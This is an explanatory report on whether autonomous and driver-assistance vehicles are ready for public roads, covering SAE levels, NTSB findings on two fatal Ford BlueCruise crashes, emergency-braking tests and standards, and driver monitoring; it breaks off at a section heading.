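# Judging the readiness of autonomous driving systems and the adequacy of hazard detection and human oversight standards

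## Who does the driving: levels of automation and the systems on the road in December 2026

Autonomous driving systems use sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The term covers two kinds of product. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains responsible. Ford, Tesla and other carmakers sell these systems on ordinary cars, and some versions let the driver take both hands off the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving while it is active. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, use an ADS.

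A car that needs a supervising driver can look identical to one that drives itself. Tesla sells the Model Y to drivers who must supervise its Full Self-Driving software, and it runs other Model Ys as robotaxis with an empty driver's seat. Anyone judging whether a vehicle is ready therefore starts by asking who must notice hazards and act on them, for that vehicle on that road. If it is a person, their attention needs as much scrutiny as the machine. Otherwise, nobody in the car will make up for what the machine misses.

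### One stopped car, three answers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses these levels in all its publications and regulatory actions. The levels describe how a human and the system divide the *dynamic driving task*, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or route. The part that involves noticing hazards and reacting to them is called *object and event detection and response* (OEDR).

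On the night of 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Chevrolet approaching from behind changed lanes just in time, but a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph then hit the Honda. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was controlling the Mach-E's steering and speed. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US crash investigator, reconstructed the collision in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

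BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. At Level 2 the machine steers and controls speed, and it may respond to much of the traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and respond to whatever the machine does not. On Interstate 10, that was the Ford's driver. The owner's manual warned, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead, does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridge supports can be mistaken for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for them endangers the traffic behind. The manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and listed the system's inability to detect and respond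 to the Honda as a contributing factor.

If the Ford were a Level 3 car, on a road and at a speed its system was designed for, the system would have to detect and avoid the Honda, and the person in the driver's seat could look away. That person would only have to take the wheel when the system asked, for instance because a sensor had failed or the suitable stretch of highway was about to end. Under J3016, the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. If it made the request only when a crash with the Honda was imminent, the fault would lie with the system.

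At Level 4 nobody in the car has any duty. The system must avoid the Honda, and if it cannot carry on afterwards, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. In J3016, *fallback* is the response when a system fails or reaches the edge of its design, and *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state the vehicle should then reach. The driver must be ready to provide the fallback at every moment at Level 2 and on request at Level 3, while a Level 4 system provides its own. Remote staff may advise a Level 4 vehicle, but the vehicle still does the driving.

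Level 0 covers warnings and brief interventions such as automatic emergency braking, Level 1 covers steering or speed control but not both together, and Level 5 is Level 4 without any limit on where and when the system works. The levels describe roles in driving and do not determine who is legally liable for a crash.

The maker assigns a vehicle's level of automation. Texas has written the SAE terms into its rules. According to the *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* of the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), an ADS performs the entire dynamic driving task at Level 3, 4 or 5, and an "automated vehicle" is one capable of Level 4 or 5. A company that wants to run such vehicles commercially must acknowledge in writing that they can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. This is the company's own declaration, so an assessor needs other evidence that the vehicles can do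 this.

### Ready for which roads

Every system below Level 5 has an *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, places and times in which its maker designed it to work. Calling a system ready therefore means little unless the domain is named. On 11 November 2026, for example, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars of Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi business, from every freeway in the state, but the cars went on carrying passengers on surface streets. Several had driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will stand until Waymo shows that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway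 situations. Waymo told CBS that it would meanwhile continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which the ban allows.

Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the places affected. Narrowing the domain is a legitimate safety measure, since a system that cannot yet handle closed lanes is safer where it will not encounter them. But an approval or safety record from October may describe a different domain from the one in force in December.

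An ODD covers conditions such as weather as well as roads. In May 2026 Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater swept one of them off a road in San Antonio, and it opened the service there to all customers only by October, after saying it had fixed the problem. Official documents tend to show the geography best. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* marks the northern California area that the state extended in November 2025, but a map of that sort leaves out rain, speed and roadworks. The area in a ride-hailing app can also differ from the ODD, because it may reflect limits unrelated to what the cars can do. Waymo's passengers in Los Angeles cannot ride to the international airport because the company is still negotiating with airport officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of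 L.A. County* (2026).

Driver assistance systems have domains too, often wider than drivers might suppose. On the 2022 Mach-E, hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph on "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that a supplier has mapped in detail. If the driver accelerates beyond that speed, the car switches to a hands-on mode that works at up to 113 mph on any road with clear lane markings. Roadworks alone do not switch the hands-free mode off. In the second crash that the NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia in March 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was doing 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone when it struck two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. Conditions that the maker left inside the domain, such as roadworks, therefore deserve as much attention from an assessor as the list of permitted roads.

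### Why good driving does not make a Level 2 system driverless

Weeks without a correction do not show that a Level 2 system could drive alone, though its owner may think so, because supervised miles measure the driver and the system together. When the driver brakes in time for something the system missed, the trip ends safely and the miss does not appear in the crash figures. Judging whether a system can operate without a driver requires evidence about those misses.

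The San Antonio Ford's cruise control could follow moving traffic at 70 mph for hours without the driver learning that it would not slow for a stationary car. The system also had no fallback of its own, because its designers assumed that a driver would be there. To turn such a product into a Level 4 system, the maker has to add the missing detection and a way of reaching a minimal risk condition, and then show that both work without human help.

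Mileage totals need the same care. Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report gives a narrower, more useful figure, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Between 22 January and 18 October, the robotaxis drove 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor, the employee who rides along to intervene.

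### What is on the road

Fleet sizes come from recall filings, state registers, enthusiasts' trackers and press estimates, which count different things. The newest figure for Waymo is 4,488, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes from two recalls filed in November that each appear to cover the whole fleet. In mid-October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the total at about 4,000. The city figures are rougher. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

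A registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Bloomberg's estimates for the four Texas cities add up to roughly 500 Waymos, but the Texas register listed 1,321 in mid-November, according to Teslarati. Growth over the autumn probably explains only part of the gap. Tesla Mag, which checks the same register daily, counted 1,841 Tesla robotaxis on 27 November in *285 Cybercab en un jour*, including 285 added that day. A few days later, Kothari used a crowd-sourced tracker to put Tesla's working fleet at just over 1,300, including cars in Florida. The smaller number is the better guide to exposure on the streets.

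The best figure for China is for 2025 and includes the United States. The International Energy Agency put the two countries' combined robotaxi fleets at 8,000 vehicles, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, which suggests that Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide ran roughly 5,000, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Waymo and Tesla alone now have about 5,800 together.

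Level 2 cars are even harder to count. The Texas register excludes them, and hands-free BlueCruise requires a subscription that an owner can start or drop while the hardware stays in the car. Only the maker knows how many are active, and an assessor should ask for that number along with the miles driven.

| System | Level | Scale and newest figure | Places | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4 | 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, per Rivers | 15 US metropolitan areas | No freeway rides since November 2026 |
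| Tesla Robotaxi, Model Y | 4 when no one supervises | 734 on the Texas register on 27 November 2026, per Tesla Mag | Texas and Florida | Company-owned cars in set service areas |
| Tesla Cybercab | 4 | 1,107 on the same register and date | Austin and Dallas; Miami due on 12 December | Two seats, no steering wheel or pedals |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | Company target of 10 million active subscriptions, per Kothari | Tesla's passenger cars | Driver must supervise throughout |
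| Ford BlueCruise, 2022 Mach-E version | 2 | Optional equipment; hands-free mode by subscription | Mapped US highways when hands-free | 80 mph hands-free; driver must watch the road |
| Chinese robotaxi operators | 4 | Perhaps 5,000 in 2025, inferred from the IEA total | Large Chinese cities | Set service areas |
| Self-driving trucks | 4 | In freight service | Texas freeways; California open to them since April 2026 | Selected freight routes |
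| Level 3 cars | 3 | One company with a California deployment permit | California | Person must take over on request |

The bottom two rows of the table contain little because there are few deployments to report. California opened its roads to the testing and deployment of heavy automated trucks only on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), while Texas has allowed automated freight since 2017. A California State Assembly document lists only one company with a permit to deploy Level 3 systems in the state.

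Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use at $29,990 plus a monthly subscription of $299, with first deliveries planned for December. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so its owner is a passenger who cannot take over the driving. It therefore cannot be a Level 2 or Level 3 car. The Texas authorization for commercial fleets does not cover privately owned cars in personal use.

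### Three bodies with different powers

NHTSA writes the safety standards for new vehicles in the United States, makes companies report crashes that involve these systems, opens investigations and can order recalls. It does not approve vehicles before sale, because American makers certify their own products, and the states decide who may operate a driverless service. It opened its investigation of the Cybercab one day after the launch in Austin (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Companies start many recalls themselves. In June 2026 Waymo reported a fault that could send its cars into closed freeway construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall of 3,871 driving systems by letter. The NTSB investigates crashes in depth and determines their probable cause, but it can only recommend changes. In its report on the two Ford crashes, it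 repeated a 2022 recommendation that NHTSA require alcohol detection in all new vehicles. WP.29, the United Nations forum in Geneva where governments agree on vehicle regulations, writes rules and leaves their enforcement to its members. It does not approve individual cars or investigate crashes. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in two votes, under the 1958 and 1998 agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The forum's officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The rules do not cover driver assistance systems such as BlueCruise.

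## Testing whether a vehicle detects a hazard in time

When Ford built the two Mach-Es that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, no US standard set minimum requirements for the features that should have warned their drivers or stopped the cars. *Forward collision warning* (FCW) alerts the driver to a predicted collision. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Both have little time to work. At 75 mph, a car covers 110 feet every second and needs about 200 feet to stop on a dry road with full braking. If it first detects a stopped car 100 feet ahead, it will hit that car at more than 50 mph.

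A useful test measures the distance at which the vehicle detects a hazard and what it does next, at the speeds people drive. Most published tests use much lower speeds.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Detection starts with sensing. A camera captures shape, colour and position in the lane, which software needs to tell a car from a bridge. However, software has to infer distance from the image, and the camera loses contrast in darkness, fog or low sun. Radar measures distance directly by timing radio echoes, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. It works at night and through fog, but shows an object's shape and exact position only coarsely. Lidar times laser pulses to build a detailed three-dimensional map of points. It works in darkness as well as daylight, though thick fog or heavy rain scatters the light. Waymo's robotaxis carry all three sensors, while Tesla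 relies on cameras. The 2022 Mach-E had a forward camera behind the windscreen, a mid-range radar behind the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners.

Software then combines the measurements into a single list of objects, a step called *sensor fusion*. If a radar echo and a camera outline appear in the same place, they probably come from the same object. The software also classifies each object, for example as a car or a pedestrian, and tracks it to predict whether its path will cross the vehicle's. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the *time to collision*, a measure of how urgent the threat is.

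The last step is the decision to warn or brake, which depends on confidence as well as urgency. The Mach-E's fusion software rated its confidence in a detected vehicle from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) required a 5. Forward collision warning (FCW) had no such threshold and could act on radar alone if the object was moving. The requirement for braking is deliberately stricter because an unnecessary chime annoys the driver, but unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash.

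A car can fail at any of these steps, and every failure looks the same from the outside because the car does not brake. In the best-known example, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Checking only the car's cameras, radar and lidar would not have revealed the problem. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it discarded her tracking history with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognized that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a one-second delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms then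 held back the response. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own AEB while its system was driving.

### Why a stopped car is hard to recognise

Radar can pick out a moving car because its speed differs from that of its surroundings. But when the radar itself is travelling at 70 mph, a stopped car ahead approaches at 70 mph, as do overhead signs, bridge supports and the guardrail on a bend. Conventional automotive radar also measures height poorly, so it may not distinguish a car in the lane from a gantry above it. The NTSB lists false detections of static objects among radar's main limitations, and adds that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only radar detects it. The system then waits for the camera to confirm the vehicle, and at night, at long range, the camera may not do so until very late.

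Designers accept some missed hazards to avoid frequent false alarms. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a commuter passes 20 signs and bridges on each trip, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a stopped car. The car would make an unnecessary full emergency stop once every 500 trips, or about once a year. Across a million such cars, this would happen thousands of times a day, often with another vehicle close behind. Stopped cars in a live freeway lane are far rarer than signs, so raising the confidence threshold removes many false alarms but misses a few real hazards, and those misses can be fatal.

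Automatic emergency braking sometimes triggers when there is no hazard. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers have complained of braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, which created a hazard that is hard to detect with the sensors on the next vehicle.

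Ford made this trade twice in the Mach-E. It required high confidence for AEB, and it set a 65 mph cut-off for the cruise control's response to stationary vehicles. Even below that speed, the cruise control slowed for a stopped car only if the sensors had identified it as a hazard.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

The San Antonio crash was the simpler case for detection. The Honda was stopped on a straight, lit stretch of interstate in clear weather, and some of its rear or hazard lights were probably on. The Ford's driver had an unobstructed view of it for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at 74.7 mph. A Chevrolet had swerved around the Honda at least five seconds earlier, so the NTSB ruled out a *cut-out*, in which a vehicle ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped one. The Ford needed to start braking roughly 200 feet away to stop in time, but its driver was mostly looking at the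 navigation screen.

Nobody can say which step failed. The Mach-E lets drivers switch AEB off even with BlueCruise running, but two of the car's recorders showed that AEB was on and that the car never requested emergency braking. The module that stores what the camera and radar detected recorded nothing about the crash, which Ford suggested was due to a sudden loss of electrical power. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it and the software may have assigned the detection too little confidence to trigger braking. These faults need different fixes, but no federal rule requires carmakers to record the data that would distinguish them.

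The Ford in the Philadelphia crash recorded the last two seconds before impact at intervals of a fifth of a second. A Toyota Prius had broken down at night in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. When the Ford arrived, the Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was climbing out. Just before that, a Hyundai Genesis had swerved around the two cars and lost control. The Ford was traveling at 72.4 mph, and its map data still listed the speed limit as 55 mph, although the limit in the work zone was 45 mph.

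| Seconds before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right, probably the Genesis; confidence 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead; confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | The same vehicle 26 feet ahead; confidence 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0 | A request for a forward collision warning, which may never have reached the driver |

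The camera reported no threat at any point. The NTSB's most likely explanation for the detection at 0.4 seconds is that it came from radar alone, and so AEB did not act on it. Yet a very low-resolution still image that the same camera saved one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet ahead in the lane and what appears to be a person beside it. The camera had captured the Elantra, but the software had not identified it as an object.

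A lower confidence threshold would have changed little. Full braking slows the car by about 22 mph per second, so 0.4 seconds of it would have removed less than 9 mph, and the Ford would still have hit the Elantra at more than 60 mph. To avoid the crash by braking alone, the Ford had to start about 1.8 seconds before impact, when its recorder still showed it tracking the Genesis. The decisive failure came before the low confidence score, in the second and a half when the Elantra was ahead and the record shows no vehicle.

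In rows of the Ford's raw data that list no vehicle, the lead vehicle's status is still recorded as "moving" because that is the default value. An investigator who reads only that column could wrongly conclude that the car was following traffic.

The road would have given a driver at least 524 feet of clear view, or about 5 seconds at 71 mph, but the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. Because the recorder went back only two seconds, the NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes or whether this was a true cut-out. The NTSB did conclude that at 45 mph the Mach-E's systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or soften the crash, based on the car's good results in track tests at similar speeds. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since those tests used a stopped car squarely in the lane, with no other car swerving away in front of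 it.

The Mach-E owner's manual would not have helped anyone predict these failures. It gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, moving or stationary, and cautions that performance can fall at night. After the crashes, Ford's representatives told the NTSB they would not expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. Because an operating range in a manual describes when a feature is switched on, an assessor should ask the maker separately for the distance at which the car detects a stopped vehicle, by day and by night, at each speed in that range.

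### What the track tests measure

The Mach-E's collision avoidance had done well in tests by three organisations whose ratings carmakers advertise: NHTSA, which runs the US New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) to score new cars for buyers; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers; and Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing programme. All three use the same basic scenarios, in which the car approaches a vehicle that is stopped, moving more slowly, or braking. The NTSB compared the top speeds in the stopped-vehicle tests, which were far below freeway speeds, with the speeds of the two crashes.

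| Test, rule or crash | Speed towards a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| US NCAP, when Ford built the cars | Up to 45 mph for the warning, 25 mph for braking |
| IIHS, when Ford built the cars | Up to 25 mph |
| IIHS, since April 2025 | Up to 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP | Up to 80 km/h (50 mph) |
| US standard FMVSS 127, not yet in force | No contact up to 62 mph; brakes must activate up to 90 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | 72.4 mph |
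| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 75 mph needs about nine times the distance it needs at 25 mph, and its sensors must detect the hazard from about nine times as far away. Passing a test at 25 mph shows that the brakes and software work at close range, but it shows almost nothing about whether the camera can recognise a dark car 200 feet away at night.

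Euro NCAP's tests come closer to the conditions of the Philadelphia crash than the others. It also tests cars with adaptive cruise control running, and in one test the vehicle ahead pulls out of the lane and reveals another with two or three seconds left before a collision. But the test goes no faster than 90 km/h (56 mph), and the revealed vehicle is moving, which makes it much easier for radar to detect. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on a Mach-E.

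In late 2024 NHTSA updated the AEB tests in its American ratings programme and added pedestrian braking, starting with 2026 models. It then delayed the changes to the 2027 model year after carmakers objected that it had not published some of its test procedures (Insurance Journal, 2025). An older car's rating may therefore rest on the 25 mph braking test, so interpreting the score requires knowing when the car was rated.

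### A binding standard, and what it leaves open

Congress ordered a minimum standard for crash avoidance technology in 2021, and in May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and pedestrian automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. A vehicle must avoid touching a moving or stopped vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, both in daylight and at night on low beams. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must still activate when a collision is imminent, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in impact speed. The vehicle must also avoid pedestrians at up to 45 mph.

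Both BlueCruise crashes happened in that upper band. To estimate what a car that meets the standard might have done, take one that can just stop from 62 mph. A car braking at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* loses speed according to

v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the starting speed and v the speed that remains. Stopping from 62 mph means v is zero, so 2ad equals 62². Now let the same car approach at 74 mph and begin to brake, equally hard, at the same point. The distance and the braking rate are unchanged, so

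v = √(74² − 62²) = √1,632 ≈ 40 mph.

The NTSB calculated an impact speed of about 39 mph using a slightly more detailed method, which put the braking point 146 feet away and allowed 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. It then applied a study of real crashes, which found that the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph, so braking too late to prevent a crash can still greatly reduce the risk of severe injury.

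The example is a best case, because the standard does not require a car at 74 mph to begin braking 146 feet away. As the NTSB reads it, the system only has to engage before impact. The Philadelphia Ford could have met that requirement by braking for only the last 0.4 seconds, and it would still have hit the Elantra at over 60 mph. The Board formally found that the new standard's parameters address the circumstances of the two crashes, but in its analysis it described the benefit of AEB above 62 mph as speculative. The analysis is the better guide. A system that meets the 62 mph test will probably provide some useful braking at 74 mph because it uses the same sensors, but buyers and regulators have no guarantee of this unless the maker publishes impact speeds for that speed range.

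Carmakers think the standard is already too strict. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all the large manufacturers, called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible with available technology", according to Autoblog's *Automakers ask NHTSA to scrap new automatic emergency braking rule* (2024). The Alliance argued that cars would have to brake far earlier than drivers expect and would be hit from behind. It asked NHTSA to adopt the European standard instead.

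The stopping distances give this objection only partial support. From 62 mph, the NTSB's car starts its emergency stop 146 feet away, about 1.6 seconds before it would hit. A driver who brakes gently for the same obstacle, with about a third of that force, starts more than 400 feet away, so the automatic stop would seem late to that driver. The objection is stronger for a driver who plans to change lanes at the last moment, because the car cannot detect that intention and would brake anyway. It is also stronger on wet roads, where the car needs more distance to stop and so must decide earlier, with less evidence. FMVSS 127 includes tests for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road or passes between two parked cars.

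NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests in November 2024, and the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the incoming Trump administration then ordered a review of recent rules, the court put the case on hold at the Department of Transportation's request, and in March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing to give carmakers two more years.

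On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and set procedures for checking that a car detects its own AEB malfunctions, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. That headline and some others in the trade press describe the extension as settled, but the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA completes the rulemaking, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*.

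NHTSA proposed the delay because current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary NCAP tests on 2025 models. The agency fears that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The test results suggest that many carmakers are not ready, which supports a delay, but they also show that cars on sale today still fail in the conditions of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, which supports keeping the deadline. The dispute is over how well AEB has to work, since nearly all new cars already have some form of it. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it voluntarily, and they had it on at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023.

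NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. The industry disputes the costs, and John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, has warned that manufacturers might withdraw some models, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The benefits grow only as new cars replace old ones, so a two-year delay also postpones the date when most cars on the road have the better brakes. For several years, anyone judging a particular model will need its actual results at 50 and 62 mph, in the dark, because a listing of AEB as equipment is little evidence of how well it works.

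### Glare, fog and the camera-only question

The new standard includes darkness but not sun glare, fog or dust. NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, detects hazards in the last three conditions. It opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in which a car using the software had entered an area of poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In 2026 NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. At this stage the agency gathers the technical evidence for or against a recall.

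The investigation concerns an ability that AEB tests do not measure. No sensor works in all conditions, so a safe system must also recognise when its sensors can no longer detect hazards well enough, and then slow down or hand over control while there is still time. An alert one second before impact comes too late to help a Level 2 driver, and a robotaxi must stop by itself because it has no driver to take over.

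The question is more pressing for Tesla because it relies on cameras. The argument for using only cameras is partly that people drive by sight. Cameras are also cheap, so the company can fit them to every car and learn from an enormous amount of driving. Using one type of sensor also avoids having to decide what to do when two types disagree. Such a disagreement probably kept the AEB from acting in Philadelphia, where the radar registered the Elantra but the camera did not confirm it.

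That crash better supports the case against camera-only designs, though. If the NTSB is right about the radar, it was the only sensor that registered the stopped car, and a camera-only design leaves it out. Low sun or fog can degrade every forward camera at once, whereas radar and lidar fail for different reasons and at different times. Lidar would also directly measure whether something solid is in the lane, a measurement the Mach-E lacked.

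Track tests in 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether a car needs lidar to detect hazards in time. In March the American video maker Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance software, and a lidar-equipped test car at a child-sized dummy. The Tesla hit the dummy in artificial fog and behind a heavy spray of water, while the lidar car stopped. The demonstration had only a few runs, the lidar's manufacturer took part, and the Tesla was not using Full Self-Driving. In July the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested 36 models, including several with lidar, in hazard scenarios on a closed highway. Two Teslas did best, each passing five of the six highway scenarios. A camera-only car with good software can therefore beat rivals with more hardware, at least when its cameras have a clear view.

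The 2025-model results that NHTSA cited in November 2026 cover current AEB systems in general, so they do not single out one choice of sensors. They weaken the idea that adding radar solves the problem. If the software discounts radar readings of stationary objects, the radar adds little in the case where it is needed. For a supervised car in good visibility, an assessor can reasonably judge how well the car detects hazards without considering which sensors it uses. For a driverless car that will meet fog or low sun, the company should have to show either that a second kind of sensor detects hazards the cameras miss or that the car reliably stops before its view becomes too poor.

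### What no test yet covers

The largest omission in the protocols above is the situation the BlueCruise cars faced. None requires a car at normal freeway speed to avoid a stopped vehicle, or even to slow enough to make the crash survivable. None combines a stopped vehicle with a cut-out at that speed either, though drivers commonly encounter stopped vehicles this way.

People on foot are less protected. The pedestrian requirement in FMVSS 127 ends at about 45 mph, and the Mach-E's pedestrian detection ended at 50. Because of those limits, neither the present technology nor the coming standard covered the Prius driver in Philadelphia, who was standing on an interstate. People whose vehicles break down, tow crews and police are routinely in the same position.

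FMVSS 127 tests run in daylight and darkness but not in rain or fog, and no US test yet measures how early a system detects that its view has deteriorated. The standard's false-alarm tests sensibly use a steel plate and parked cars, but they omit the signs and bridges that led Ford to its 65 mph cut-off. A carmaker could meet every requirement up to 62 mph and still switch off the cruise control's response to stopped cars above 65 mph.

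The US tests also do not cover how features interact. They measure AEB on its own, but a driver using hands-free steering depends on AEB, cruise control and speed limit data at once. The NTSB recommended that Ford keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running, but no US rule requires this of any manufacturer.

A good result in automatic emergency braking (AEB) tests covers only a small part of what a driverless vehicle must do. The tests use a dummy car or pedestrian in a marked lane. Robotaxis have mishandled stopped school buses and closed construction lanes, where a vehicle must correctly interpret a sign, a flashing light or a row of cones as well as detect it in time.

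## Judging whether driver monitoring keeps a person attentive

In the last five seconds before each of the BlueCruise crashes, the Ford's *driver monitoring system* (DMS) classified the driver as attentive, but neither driver braked or steered. A DMS estimates whether the driver, who is the only backup at Level 2, is paying attention, and issues alerts when the driver seems distracted.

### How a car estimates attention

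The older method uses a sensor to measure *torque*, the twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel, and the car alerts the driver after a set time without any. In the Mach-E's hands-required mode, the first alert comes after 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers about 1,500 feet. Torque is poor evidence of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight fixed to the rim can imitate a hand. A careful driver on a straight road may also hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to register. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida. Its driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected torque for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB later pressed six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method.

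The Mach-E also has a camera on top of the steering column, pointed at the driver's face. Software tracks the head and eyes to estimate which *gaze zone* the driver is looking at, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. The car issues an alert when the driver has looked at other zones for five seconds without a break. In hands-free mode, the car monitors attention with the camera alone.

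Alerts escalate if the driver does not respond. A Mach-E driver who is looking at the instrument cluster first gets a message there, with a chime three seconds later. A driver looking elsewhere off the road gets the message and the chime together. The car then gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. Some systems add a *lockout*, which prevents the driver from switching the automation back on for the rest of the drive. Without a lockout, a driver who has slept through every warning can switch it back on immediately.

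Designers have reasons to allow brief glances away from the road. A driver who checks the next lane through a side window is looking away by Ford's measure, and drivers would learn to ignore a chime that sounded at every such check. The time allowed has to be short, however, because a car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in five seconds.

Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it works only while a person is steering. Alcohol had impaired the Philadelphia driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. No system in her car could have detected this while BlueCruise was steering.

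### Why watching a reliable system is hard

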